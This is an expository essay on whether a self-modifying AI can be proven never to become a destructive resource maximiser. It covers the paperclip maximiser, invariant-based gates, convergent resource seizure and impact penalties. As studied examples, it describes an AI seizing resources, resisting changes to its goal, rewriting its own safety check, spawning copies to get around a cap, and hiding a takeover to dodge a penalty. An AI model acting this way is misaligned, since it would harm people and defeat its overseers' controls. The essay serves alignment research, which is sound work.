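# Can a Self-Modifying AI Be Proven Never to Become a Destructive Resource Maximiser?

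## Background: self-modifying AI, friendliness and the paperclip maximiser

A self-modifying agent is an AI system that can change its own code, parameters or goals, or build its replacement. Since the early 2000s, a small group of researchers has hoped to prove mathematically that such a system would keep acting for the good of humanity however often it rewrote itself. A more modest hope is to prove only that it would never strip the world of resources for a worthless end.

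Suppose a company builds an AI to run a paperclip factory, tells it to make as many paperclips as it can, and lets it edit its own program whenever an edit would raise output. The first edits improve scheduling and reduce wasted wire. Later edits make the AI a better planner in general, and a good enough planner could treat the power grid, the neighbouring farmland and the people on it as inputs to paperclip production. The instruction sets no limit on how many paperclips to make. Before switching the AI on, the company would like a guarantee that covers it and every later version. The difficulty is deciding what to guarantee and whether anyone could prove it.

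### Self-modification

An agent can modify itself in four ways. It can edit its code, for instance by replacing a slow search routine with a faster one. It can retrain its parameters, the numbers inside a neural network that determine how the network responds to an input, which changes its behaviour but not its program text. It can change its goals, the standard by which it ranks outcomes. Or it can leave itself unchanged and build a separate system to take over its work, much as AI systems already write a good deal of the code for later models. The word "successor" covers both this new system and the later version of an agent that has edited itself, because a guarantee about edits alone would no longer hold once the agent built a new system.

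It is unclear where self-modification begins. Readers debated this under a 2013 post announcing *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. One commenter objected that any agent modifies itself whenever it takes in information about the world. Another offered the pocket calculator as a counterexample, since it stores whatever number the user types but applies the same rules to every number. That seems right for calculators, but the distinction is harder to apply to a universal Turing machine, the textbook model of a general-purpose computer. Its rules are also fixed, yet it can read any other program from its memory and behave exactly as that program would. Whether its "code" or only its "data" has changed depends on how the observer defines the two. Anyone who wants a proof therefore has to stipulate which changes need approval and which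 count as ordinary learning.

### Friendliness

The capitalised word Friendliness comes from *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which used "Friendly AI" to mean the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition covers systems far beyond the human level as well as those only just able to plan, so Yudkowsky ruled out any solution that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs. Such a solution might work for a while but would then fail completely.

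It is harder to specify what a Friendly AI would do. One of Yudkowsky's quick summaries included eliminating "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but he warned that this makes sense to other humans and would mean little to an early AI. His longer answer treats each person as a sum of layers: the mental design that nearly all humans share, abilities that vary along a bell curve, and personal beliefs and memories. If the shared layers of everyone on Earth were superimposed, selfish preferences would mostly cancel out, since each favours a different person, while altruistic ones would reinforce each other. A Friendly AI should converge on the preferences that reinforce each other, whatever its programmers' personal opinions.

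This is far from the formula that a proof needs. But Yudkowsky also required any definition to settle at least the cases on which human intuitions already agree. The example was an AI that exterminates humanity to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. Yudkowsky guessed that at least 95% of people would call that unFriendly. People may therefore agree much more about what to rule out than about what to aim for.

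Ruling out harmful behaviour does not make an AI Friendly, however. In a LessWrong discussion, *how much friendliness is enough*, one participant stressed the difference between an AI that merely does not kill people and one that people could trust to build the future on its own. Only the latter is Friendly in Yudkowsky's sense.

### The paperclip maximiser

Yudkowsky first raised the idea of a paperclip-making AI on a mailing list, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom then gave it its best-known form in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Bostrom first used the example to argue that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, could have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible and would resist any attempt to change that goal. He later used it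 to describe an accident in which a well-meaning team makes a serious mistake in designing the goal system, and the resulting AI turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom also expected a superintelligence to modify itself by improving its own source code.

The idea has an exact version. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, gives the agent a utility function (a rule that assigns a number to each possible history of the world) that is linear in the number of paperclips and in how long each one lasts. If the *i*-th paperclip exists for *t*ᵢ seconds over the lifetime of the universe, then

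U = t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + …

and the agent takes whichever action it expects to make U largest. An agent with limited computing power fits the description too, so long as it always prefers, among the actions it has managed to evaluate, the one it expects to yield more paperclips. Human life appears nowhere in the sum, so the death of every human would not in itself lower U. Matter and energy raise it, and the agent therefore seeks them out, as formal models predict for agents with many other goals. The freedom to rewrite itself does not help either. Replacing the paperclip goal with a kinder one would lead to fewer paperclips, and the agent judges the replacement by the goal it has now.

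"Paperclips" stands for any worthless thing that could fill the world. According to the LessWrong wiki entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, the example was chosen because nobody was likely to build such a machine and because paperclips, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, stir no strong feelings. Giant mechanical clocks would do just as well, provided that even someone with a very broad view of what is valuable would see no value in them. The entry also lists related cases in which the goal has some value on a small scale, such as an AI that ends cancer by vaporising every human, or one that measures happiness by smiles and covers the galaxy in tiny smiling faces.

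The wiki entry also notes that many people have misread the story as one about a bad instruction, as in the factory above. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a case where the designers give the AI some other goal, perhaps a perfectly good one, and its internal processes settle on something that looks arbitrary to humans. Checking the instruction alone would reveal the fault in the factory case but not in Yudkowsky's, so a useful guarantee has to cover what the agent and its successors actually pursue.

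In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans describes the danger in terms of resources: an AI with a simple goal gains so much power that all resources go to that goal and none remain for any other use. Such an AI is a destructive resource maximiser if it converts whatever matter and energy it can reach into something of no value to anyone else. The non-destruction property is the claim that neither a given agent nor any of its successors ever becomes one. This claim is deliberately weak. An AI that did nothing would satisfy it, and so might an AI that lied to its owners or helped one country conquer another.

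### What a proof about a program is

A formal proof about a program needs a specification, which states exactly what the program should do, and a set of assumptions about the programming language, the hardware and the surroundings. A derivation leads from the assumptions and the program text to the specification in small logical steps, and a separate program, the checker, confirms that every step follows the rules.

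The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a project with Ziming Liu that trained a small neural network to add binary numbers. An automated tool then studied the network and wrote the method it had learned as ordinary Python code. It was the method children learn at school, which goes through the digits one at a time and carries when necessary. The team translated the code into Dafny, a language built for verification, and proved that it meets its specification, which is that the output equals the sum of the inputs for every pair of inputs, including those that never appeared in training. Testing could not establish this, because there are infinitely many pairs. The speaker called it a toy example, and the proof covers only the extracted code, not the network itself.

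Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. *Provably safe systems* (2023) points out that checking takes few resources and that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood. People could therefore in principle accept a proof from an AI they do not trust, provided they trust the checker and understand the specification.

The assumptions behind a proof deserve as much attention as its derivation. *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), published by MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky works, gives an example from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could invert his encryption system only if they could factor a certain number *n* into primes. Cryptographers called the system "provably secure" because factoring is hard when *n* is large enough. If somebody found a fast way to factor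 large numbers, Rabin's theorem would still be true, but the messages would no longer be secret.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* argues that a self-modifying agent needs more than the testing most software gets, because the risk accumulates with each modification. Suppose each modification carries an independent chance *p* of catastrophic failure. The chance of getting through *n* modifications unharmed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a thousand, an agent has about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand modifications and less than one chance in 20,000 of surviving ten thousand. Testing can make *p* small, but some risk remains at every step. A proof is only as strong as its axioms, but if they are true, it adds no significant new risk each time. The argument covers only certain kinds of modification, at least in the early stages, when the changes take place inside a computer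 chip, an unusually predictable environment.

### Safety, liveness, invariants and gates

Computer scientists distinguish safety properties from liveness properties by the kind of evidence that could refute them. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as a lift moving with its doors open. One recorded trip with open doors is enough to refute it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as a lift arriving after someone presses the button. No finite wait can refute it, because the lift might still arrive. The non-destruction property has the form of a safety property. Friendliness combines both kinds, because Yudkowsky's definition requires benefit as well as the absence of harm.

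The usual way to prove a safety property is to find an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves. For example, we know without examining every possible game that a chess bishop that starts on a white square stays on white squares, because every legal bishop move keeps the colour. In symbols, if the condition I holds in the starting state, and I(s) implies I(s′) whenever a permitted step leads from s to s′, then I holds in every state the system can reach. If I also excludes the bad event, the bad event never happens.

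A self-modifying agent's permitted steps include rewriting itself, so it needs a gate, a procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed self-modification. A sound gate never accepts a change that breaks the specification, though it may reject some changes that meet it. A complete gate never rejects a change that meets the specification, though it may accept some that break it. Either property is trivial to achieve alone. For example, a gate that rejects every change is sound, but the AI behind it never improves.

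A sound gate at one step does not protect the whole chain of successors. It might approve a harmless new version that has no gate of its own, and that version's next rewrite would go unchecked. The specification must therefore require each successor both to behave acceptably and to keep a sound gate for later versions. The logical difficulties start here, because the agent must reason about the reliability of reasoning much like its own.

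### Three meanings of "provably friendly"

People who call an AI "provably friendly" may have any of three claims in mind, and much confusion comes from mixing them up.

On one reading, humans prove that the superintelligence is or will be Friendly. They may get help from weaker AI systems, but they don't rely on a superintelligence. However, systems weak enough to be safe assistants may be too weak to find the answer.

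On another, the AI proves to itself that it is Friendly. Before any major edit to its own code, it confirms that the edit will not make it unFriendly. Humans may be unable to follow the proof. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's work on self-modification belongs here, as does any gate the agent itself operates.

The remaining possibility is that the AI proves its Friendliness to humans. The proof has to be sound, since a clever system might persuade people of something false. People also have to accept it because it is sound, not because they like its tone, so they must be able to understand and verify it with enormous confidence. A mechanical checker would do much of this work, but it could not establish whether the specification matches what people meant.

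The same three readings apply to the non-destruction property, and a result under one of them need not carry over to the others.

### The main views

There are five broad views on whether anyone can state, prove and rely on the non-destruction property. Some researchers would start narrow, because a ban on one terrible outcome looks easier to write down than everything humanity wants. Their critics reply that even the narrow claim is hard to define, since words like "destructive" and "worthless" depend on human values. Others appeal to theorems of logic and computer science to argue that no single method could correctly judge every possible self-modifying program. *Provably safe systems* and similar proposals would verify changes or actions one at a time, without first proving anything about the whole mind. Finally, some hold that proof is the wrong standard, because a theorem can be true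 of a mathematical model while the machine being modelled does something else.

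## The case for proving a narrow negative property first

The main reason to start with the non-destruction property is its logical form. It is a safety property, so people can prove it with an invariant, which takes one proof for the first version of the agent and one for each kind of permitted change. If the agent can change itself in only a few ways, a few proofs cover every version it could become, and nobody has to predict later versions or understand how they work.

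### A program that may rewrite its planner

Consider a purchasing program that may buy at most 100 units of some resource and records how many it has bought in a counter, *r*. One part of the program, the planner, chooses what to order and can be as complicated as anyone likes. The other part is a short check that every order must pass. The check approves an order of *a* units only if *r* + *a* ≤ 100, and then adds *a* to *r*. The program may rewrite its planner at any time, but it cannot alter the check, and only the check can change *r*.

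Write rₙ for the value of the counter after n steps. At the start r₀ = 0, which is below the limit. Now suppose that rₙ ≤ 100 and look at what the next step could be. If the planner does some thinking, or rewrites its own code, the counter stays where it was. The same is true if the check refuses an order. If the check approves an order for a units, then

rₙ₊₁ = rₙ + a ≤ 100,

because the check approves no other kind. So rₙ₊₁ ≤ 100 in every case, and by induction the counter never exceeds 100.

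This proof assumes nothing about the planner, so it would be just as short if the planner were a superintelligence that had rewritten itself a billion times. By contrast, proving that the program will eventually buy at least ten units would require showing that the planner will place the orders and that no series of rewrites can postpone them forever. That takes detailed knowledge of the planner, which is the part nobody can predict.

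The check also has to require that a is zero or more. If it accepted negative amounts, the planner could enter a fictitious order for −50 units, then a real one for 50, and repeat the pair indefinitely. The counter would stay under 100 and the theorem about r would remain true while the warehouse filled up.

The proof fails if the program can rewrite the check. Suppose r is 90 and the program installs a new check that approves everything. The rewrite itself breaks no limit, because r is still 90, but the next order, for 60 units, takes r to 150. The induction fails in the case of an approved order, which relied on knowing what the check does.

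One repair is to strengthen the invariant to require both that r ≤ 100 and that the current check approves only orders that keep r ≤ 100. Each new check then needs its own proof, and a gate must verify that proof before the new check takes over. If the program can rewrite the gate too, the same problem recurs for the gate, and the program ends up having to rely on its own proofs.

Successors cause a different failure. If the program leaves the check intact but builds a copy of itself whose counter starts at zero, the proof applies to the copy word for word. The original and the copy can then each buy 100 units without breaking their own limits. With k copies, the total can reach 100(k + 1).

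This too has a repair. A program that builds a successor could be made to give up part of its own unspent allowance, so that the allowances never add up to more than 100. If the i-th program has allowance Lᵢ and counter rᵢ, the invariant becomes

rᵢ ≤ Lᵢ for every i, and L₁ + L₂ + … ≤ 100,

which keeps the combined purchases at 100 or less. The induction then goes through again, provided that the rule applies to every successor. A program that emailed its source code to a stranger and asked them to run it would have a successor outside the proof.

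### Yudkowsky's argument for proof

By 2005, Yudkowsky's *Technical definitions of FAI* had divided Friendly AI into four problems. One is to specify a class of invariants that a self-improving system can provably stay within, and another is to build a system that proves it follows a given invariant. The third is to find a method for translating a human intention into an invariant, and the last is to "Intend something good."

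Someone who favours the narrow property can work on the first two problems with something like a resource limit and leave the translation of human intentions for later. But Yudkowsky saw that the class of invariants has to be rich enough to express whatever the translation produces. A spending cap is easy to write as an invariant, but that is little evidence that anyone could write Yudkowsky's example of an intention, "implement the collective volition of humankind", in the same form.

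In a September 2005 mailing-list comment, which MIRI later reprinted, Yudkowsky gave a reason to insist on proof. A proof in an axiomatic system is not certain, because the axioms might contradict each other without anyone having noticed. But if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, because the steps, unlike separately tested modifications, are not independent sources of failure.

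This holds only if a machine checks the steps, because human readers can miss errors even in a short proof. MIRI describes a 2007 digital signature scheme whose designers published a four-page security proof. Two years later, other cryptographers showed that the scheme was easy to break, and the proof contained an error that nobody had spotted.

If proofs are checked mechanically, a single bug in the checker could let through any number of bad rewrites. Davis (2009), in *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover*, addresses this by starting from a checker that accepts only proofs made of the most primitive steps. This checker is simple enough for mathematicians to confirm that it is sound by reading it and arguing about it.

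A proof of the narrow property can be trusted if the axioms are consistent, which is a fairly weak requirement. A consistent theory can prove some false statements, but if it includes ordinary arithmetic, it cannot prove a false "never" claim about a program. Suppose a theory proved that r never exceeds 100, yet on some run r reached 150 at step 7,000. The theory could also prove from a record of those 7,000 steps that r does exceed 100, so it would be inconsistent. "Eventually" claims lack this protection. A consistent theory can prove that a certain program will one day halt when in fact it runs for ever, because no finite record of the program running contradicts the claim.

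Yudkowsky modelled this approach on the verification of computer chips. In the 2005 comment, he says that no known algorithm could prove a processor design correct by itself within the age of the universe, but that engineers can do it by choosing the lemmas, the intermediate results that divide a proof into manageable pieces, and letting a machine verify the whole. Hunt's *Hardware Verification & Big Theorems* describes one such proof, for a processor design called the FM9801. The specification takes about 900 lines and treats the processor as executing one instruction at a time. The design takes 3,300 lines and is much harder to follow, because it overlaps instructions and predicts which branch a program will take. Jun Sawada used a theorem prover called ACL2 to verify the entire design, proving that it always computes the same results as the specification. Part of the work was to define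 and verify an invariant.

In December 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that programmers with deep insight into intelligence should create a mind that changes itself through "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications". "Noncatastrophic" is close to the non-destruction property, since it allows a poor change as long as the change doesn't end in disaster. But Yudkowsky applied this weaker standard to single changes, and his goal was still a Friendly AI. In the next sentence, which MIRI also quotes, he wrote that this was the only way he could see to aim precisely enough to create one. Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why* is similarly ambitious, calling for techniques that would let an AI make a billion self-modifications in a row without losing the guarantee that its values stay the same.

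In an online discussion about whether people could find a hidden plan by inspecting an AI's code, one participant agreed that nobody knows how to formalise "sane and friendly" but thought developers might be able to prove "some useful but weaker property". The participant's example was a proof that a particular data structure determines how strongly the AI believes various claims, which would let people look up its beliefs with a debugging tool.

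The reply was sceptical. Somebody would have to define belief first, and whether a sentence is a lie depends partly on the reader. The sceptic also pointed out that engineers can prove that an aircraft's autopilot software will not hang and that it updates the controls on time, for example every tenth of a second. As far as the sceptic knew, they cannot prove, even in easy cases, that it will never crash a simulated plane when the crash was avoidable. "Never crashes the plane" is a safety property, so it has the right logical form, but it is harder to prove because the proof needs a model of the air and the aircraft as well as the program.

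### Gordon's adaptive agents

Diana Gordon, who later published as Diana Spears, tried the inductive method on agents that learn. Her starting point was *The First Law of Robotics*, in which Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked how to formalise "harm" in the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot must not harm humans, and how an agent could avoid harm without an impractical amount of computation. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, Gordon (2000) considered the law too general to implement directly and replaced it with specific properties that a computer can test, such as never deleting a user's file.

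Each of Gordon's agents follows a plan written as a finite-state automaton, a fixed set of states joined by arrows. In each state the agent may take certain actions, and its action, together with the actions it observes the other agents taking, determines which arrow it follows next. In the running example, a mission to another planet, a far rover collects samples and hands them to an intermediary rover, which delivers them to a lander, and the lander transmits data to Earth. Gordon wanted the three plans together to ensure that the intermediary never delivers while the lander is transmitting, and that whenever the far rover delivers, the lander eventually receives.

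Before the mission, a model checker confirms both properties by searching every state the combined plans can reach. In the field, the agents adapt by evolutionary learning, which makes small changes to a plan and keeps those that work well enough. For instance, if the lander's transmitter breaks, a change might delete the transmit action. Each change could violate a property that held before, and repeating the full search every time may take too long for a machine that has to react quickly.

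Gordon first worked out which changes need no rechecking. A plan is the set of all action sequences it allows, and a property holds of the plan if it holds of every sequence in the set. Deleting an arrow, or narrowing the conditions for following it, can only make the set smaller. Anything true of all the original sequences is still true of those that remain, so removals preserve every property. Additions can enlarge the set, so they may not preserve a property. Changes that move an action from one arrow to another fall in between.

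| Change to a single plan | Always preserves "never" properties? | Always preserves "eventually" properties? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete an arrow or narrow its conditions | Yes | Yes |
| Move an action to an arrow that already exists, or let the agent stay in the same state | Yes | No |
| Move an action to a new arrow leading to another state | No | No |
| Add an arrow or widen its conditions | No | No |

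The second row shows why "never" properties are easier to keep. An agent that now stays where it is instead of moving on takes no action that it could not take before, so it cannot break a ban. However, it might wait for ever and never give a required response. Removing too many arrows from a plan may leave it with no allowed sequences at all, so that it satisfies every property trivially. Gordon notes that the learner has to check that the new plan is still of some use.

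When each agent has its own plan and changes it separately, only removals are still safe without a recheck. In the rover example, the lander might change its plan to keep transmitting where it used to switch to receiving. Taken alone, this "stay in the same state" change is harmless. But it lets the three machines reach a combined state in which the intermediary is delivering while the lander is transmitting, which is the clash Gordon wanted to rule out. The purchasing program and its copy failed in much the same way, because each kept to its own limit but together they exceeded the limit for the whole.

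Gordon gives a larger example from 1991, when New York's electric utilities were short of power and AT&T tried to help by connecting its own generators to the local grid. This caused a local overload, and AT&T lost its own power. Its regional network then failed, and the failure spread until air travel stopped across the country.

For changes that do need a recheck, Gordon designed tests that look only at what has changed. Suppose a single plan satisfies a "never" property and the agent widens the conditions on one arrow to allow a new action. The test checks whether the agent could ever reach the start of that arrow and, if so, whether the new action is forbidden. No other violation is possible because the old plan was safe. This procedure carries out the inductive step from the purchasing program and gives a gate that is sound and complete for that type of change. The matching test for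 "eventually" properties is sound but not complete, so it sometimes rejects harmless changes.

Gordon timed the tests on three agents with up to 45 states each (91,125 combined states) and averaged the results over 30 runs. For "never" properties, the quick test took about two millionths of a second, compared with a fifth of a second for a full search, making it roughly 100,000 times faster. For "eventually" properties, it took six millionths of a second, compared with 48 minutes, which is the half-billion-fold speedup Gordon reports.

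The larger figure needs careful reading because in those runs the full search found and followed up more than 12,000 violations on average, while the quick test only had to mark the change as inadvisable. In a separate experiment with plans of the same size but a different kind of change, a full check of "eventually" properties found no violations and took under a second. The quick test was also wrong half the time on the larger plans, and every error was a false alarm. Gordon responds that an agent with such a fast test can keep trying changes until one passes. With separate plans and the most general kind of change, the speedups were far smaller, about 230-fold for "never" properties and eightfold for "eventually" ones.

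These plans are much simpler than a general agent. Each is a finite table, and the agent can change its entries but not the procedures that change and check them. Gordon's agents are therefore always like the purchasing program that cannot alter its check. The actions are also just labels from a fixed list. A proof can establish that "deliver" and "transmit" never happen together, but it doesn't show what delivering does to the world. An agent that can write new code is not limited to such a list. Even for simple plans, the methods do not cover chance or properties with deadlines.

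Gordon, by then publishing as Spears, told MIRI in an interview that the plans in the experiments were tiny by real-world standards, and that she had always found formal methods hard to scale to complex problems because of the computation they require. Over her career she had come to favour checking systems while they run.

### What AI theorem proving changes

Yudkowsky also considered the difficulty of scaling in a 2005 comment that MIRI reprinted. He hoped that provably correct rewrites would be manageable if the AI could reason deductively at least as well as a human mathematician. He granted that this might be as hard as building AI in the first place, but he was already planning to build one.

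AI has since reached that level. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. OpenAI and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disagree about where the method came from, but their dispute doesn't affect whether the proof is correct. In November OpenAI settled how many operations a Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, requires in a standard model of computation. That proof is also computer-checked, as Andreas Maier (December 2026) describes in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...*.

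This removes much of one old obstacle. In the chip proofs that Yudkowsky admired, people had to choose the lemmas, which takes skill and a great deal of time. Finding the right invariant is similar work. In the purchasing program, it meant noticing that "r ≤ 100" was too weak once the check could change, and working out what to add. An AI that can find a new proof about fluid flow can probably find many such invariants, and developers don't need to trust the AI because a simple checker can confirm the result.

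It also helps that people who verify software usually develop a program and its proof together, shaping the code so that the proof goes through. A self-modifying agent could do the same, discarding any rewrite it could not easily prove safe and trying another, much as Gordon suggested for the quick tests.

The proofs could still take too long. At 88 hours each, a billion proofs done one after another would take about ten million years, though most rewrites should need far easier proofs than Navier–Stokes. If the check is small and separate from everything else, proving that a rewrite leaves it unchanged may only require comparing two files. If the agent's safety instead depends on the detailed behaviour of a large neural network, each retraining could require a new and very long proof, and there may be no simple reason for the network's good behaviour that a proof could use. The amount of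 proving therefore depends heavily on how the designers build the agent, which they must decide before the self-modification starts.

Timing also matters because induction preserves whatever property the agent starts with, good or bad. *What I Think, If Not Why* describes a default case in which researchers with a shallow understanding build an AI that improves itself haphazardly while its values drift. Eventually the AI becomes clever enough to guarantee that further changes preserve its values, which are then frozen for ever. A paperclip maximiser with an excellent theorem prover could use it to ensure that every successor also maximised paperclips. Better provers therefore help only if the agent has the right invariant before it can protect its values from change.

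A prover also cannot choose the theorem. The Navier–Stokes agents worked on a precise question that mathematicians had written down years before. Nobody has defined as precisely what it means for an AI never to become a destructive resource maximiser. For the purchasing program, counting units of a single resource avoided this problem, but a cap of that kind would also stop an AI from buying the 101st unit for a hospital.

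## The objection that the narrow property is nearly as hard to define as friendliness

A destructive resource maximiser makes things of no value to anyone else, so deciding whether an agent is one seems to require knowing what everyone else values. For example, a paperclip factory and a hospital both use steel, electricity and land, and an inventory of the atoms and joules would not show which of them is wasteful. People can tell because they care about the sick and already have enough paperclips. If that knowledge of values is needed, specifying the narrow property would require much of the same information as defining friendliness.

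The LessWrong wiki entry *value laden* gives the general argument. A category is value-laden if an agent can't apply it reliably without a lot of complicated information about human goals. Suppose an AI is to cure cancer without any important side effects. A 5% rise in a patient's thyroid-stimulating hormone probably doesn't matter, but a 5% rise in serotonin that changes the patient's emotional state does. The AI could predict both changes perfectly and still not know which is important, because that depends on what people want. People make such judgements without effort, so they tend to underestimate how much information goes into them. A companion entry, *complexity of value*, applies the same reasoning to friendliness. It argues that an AI that does the right thing is not simple to specify, though one that maximises diamonds may be.

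An AI can strip the world of resources even if its final goal is not worthless. Banning particular final goals, such as making paperclips, would avoid the word "worthless" but would not rule this out.

### How harmless goals lead to resource seizure

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a simple mathematical model of an agent that needs resources to act. The model divides the universe into regions, each with its own state. At every time step the agent chooses an action for each region, and the action and the region's current state determine its next state. The agent's resources limit which actions it can choose, and it has to divide them among the regions without using any resource twice. Actions can consume, preserve or produce resources. Technology also counts as a resource because, for example, a machine that turns ore into steel makes new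 actions possible.

The agent gives the final state of each region a score and adds the scores up:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent then follows whichever feasible plan leads to the highest U. It is indifferent to a region if that region's score is the same whatever state the region ends in.

Suppose a medical AI scores its laboratory by the number of cancer patients it cures and is indifferent to a nearby village. Let u be the best score it can reach outside the village without taking anything from the village, and let v be a score it could reach with the village's resources. Assume also that taking those resources returns at least as much as it uses, as a solar panel does once it has generated the energy used to make it, and that the resources needed at the start don't compete with the rest of the plan. The main theorem is that if v > u, every optimal plan takes something from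 the village.

The village contributes a constant c to the total because the agent is indifferent to it. Any plan that takes nothing from the village scores at most u + c. A plan that takes the village's resources can score v + c, which is higher, so no plan that leaves the village alone is optimal. If the laboratory could cure 1,000 patients with its own electricity and 1,001 with the village's, the AI would take the village's electricity.

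An agent that cares a little about the village may still take from it. If the agent's scores for the village's best and worst states differ by at most Δ, every optimal plan still takes from the village whenever v > u + Δ. For example, if Δ is worth five cured patients, the village might be safe from an AI that could use the village's electricity to cure one more patient, but not from one that could cure ten more.

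Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of cells containing 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which turns it permanently into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can spend a unit to change a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Its score is the number of 1s, weighted by region. Suppose people live in a region that reads 0110 and like it that way, and the only other region reads 0000. If the agent gives the people's region no weight, it burns all four of their cells and uses the energy to turn the other region into 1111. If it gives their region twice the weight of the other, it burns cells in the other region and turns 0110 into 1111. The people lose their pattern in both cases because the agent doesn't value their region in the way they do.

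Some writers have replied that a powerful AI would find it easier to trade with people, or would go into space, where there is far more energy. In the model, the agent trades only as long as trade yields more than force. Plentiful energy in space doesn't protect people on Earth either, since the agent can take that energy and the Earth's too. Showing that an AI would leave the Earth's surface alone would require showing that stripping it uses more resources than it yields. That looks difficult, because sunlight alone delivers about 10⁷ joules to each square metre of land each day.

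The theorem assumes that the agent finds the best possible plan, that it is separate from the world it acts on, and that regions of the universe affect each other only through the agent's resources. An AI that follows habits or settles for a good-enough plan might behave differently. But for anything close to a maximiser, banning final goals such as making paperclips is not enough, because the goal of curing cancer would also lead it to seize resources. A definition has to limit what the agent does to reach its goal.

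### Forbidden products and resource caps

The simplest candidate is a list of forbidden products. If Nₚ(t) is the number of items of type p that the agent and its successors have made by time t, the specification is

Nₚ(t) = 0 for every p on the list and every t.

A list that includes paperclips rules out the original story. It doesn't rule out giant mechanical clocks unless somebody thought to include them, and it doesn't stop the medical AI, whose laboratories nobody would want to ban. Arbital's *Low impact*, an article from a reference site on AI alignment, also points out that a list of forbidden effects is most likely to fail when the AI gains the ability to affect something new.

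A cap on matter or energy avoids naming products. If eᵢ(t) is the energy that the i-th agent in the family of successors has used by time t, the cap is

e₀(t) + e₁(t) + e₂(t) + … ≤ E for every t.

This rules out covering a continent with factories of any kind, and it has the same form as the limit on the purchasing program. But "used" is hard to define. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite an estimate that an average square metre of land holds around 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in its plant life. A square kilometre therefore holds about 10¹⁴ joules, much of which an agent could release with a match that supplies about a thousand joules. If the cap counts only the energy from the match, the agent can burn down forests. It could also persuade a government to build the paperclip factories with the government's own electricity.

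If the cap instead counts everything that follows from the agent's actions, it counts far too much, because every action affects nearly everything that happens later. The cap needs to measure how different the agent makes the world, which requires comparing the world with how it would have been otherwise.

### Penalties on impact

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, make the comparison with a world in which nobody ever turned the AI on. They give the AI the utility function

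U = u − μR,

where u is the task, R measures the AI's impact and μ sets how much impact matters. They keep u bounded so that no amount of success can outweigh a huge R, although a bounded task can still lead to unbounded behaviour, for instance if the AI keeps checking that it has finished.

To measure R, they propose describing the world with millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. If V stands for one combination of values, then

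R = the largest value, over all V, of |P(V | AI on) − P(V | AI off)|.

The listed quantities do not need perfect definitions, because an AI that covered the Earth in factories would disturb so many of them that it could hardly keep R small.

But the choice of quantities still depends on human values. *Low-impact agency*, a review by Naiff and Goel (2023), repeats an example of Armstrong's in which the AI's ordinary work slightly unbalances the Earth and, over a billion years, shifts the orbits of the planets. Killing every human would displace a trivial amount of mass by comparison, so a measure based on mass would rank the orbital shift as the greater impact. To rank the two correctly, the designers have to choose quantities that reflect what people care about.

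Penalties can also create bad incentives. Arbital describes an AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death rate where it would have been without the cure. The designers could exempt all consequences of completing the task, but then an AI told to paint every car pink might use pink nanomachines that keep replicating, because the replication would be exempt too. People want to exempt the drivers' surprise but not the nanomachines, and the obvious way to distinguish them is to judge one acceptable and the other bad.

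An earlier design, *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, tries to keep the task's consequences small by having the AI make a paperclip inside a sealed box that later explodes. One reader suggested that the AI might make the paperclip and then take over the universe so that nobody ever found out. The author replied that the penalty depends on what the AI itself can predict, so a takeover would count even if people never noticed it. The reader answered that the AI could accept the penalty if it was small enough. They disagree partly about the weight of the penalty, since a heavier one makes a secret takeover less attractive but also makes the AI less likely to produce anything.

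Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, avoid listing quantities. They measure how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals, on the theory that large effects on the world make many goals easier or harder. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then did its best at that goal, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

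penalty(s, a) = the sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s).

R is now the reward for the task and λ is the penalty weight. The scale is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), the agent's total ability if it does nothing.

### A worked example

Suppose a factory AI has three auxiliary goals: growing food, supplying electricity and stockpiling steel. If it does nothing, it could score 10 on each, so the scale is their sum, 30. It can either fill today's order from stock or seize the neighbouring farm and the power grid.

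| Action | Food | Electricity | Steel | Penalty ÷ 30 | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fill the order | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Seize farm and grid | 1 | 25 | 16 | 1 | 1 |

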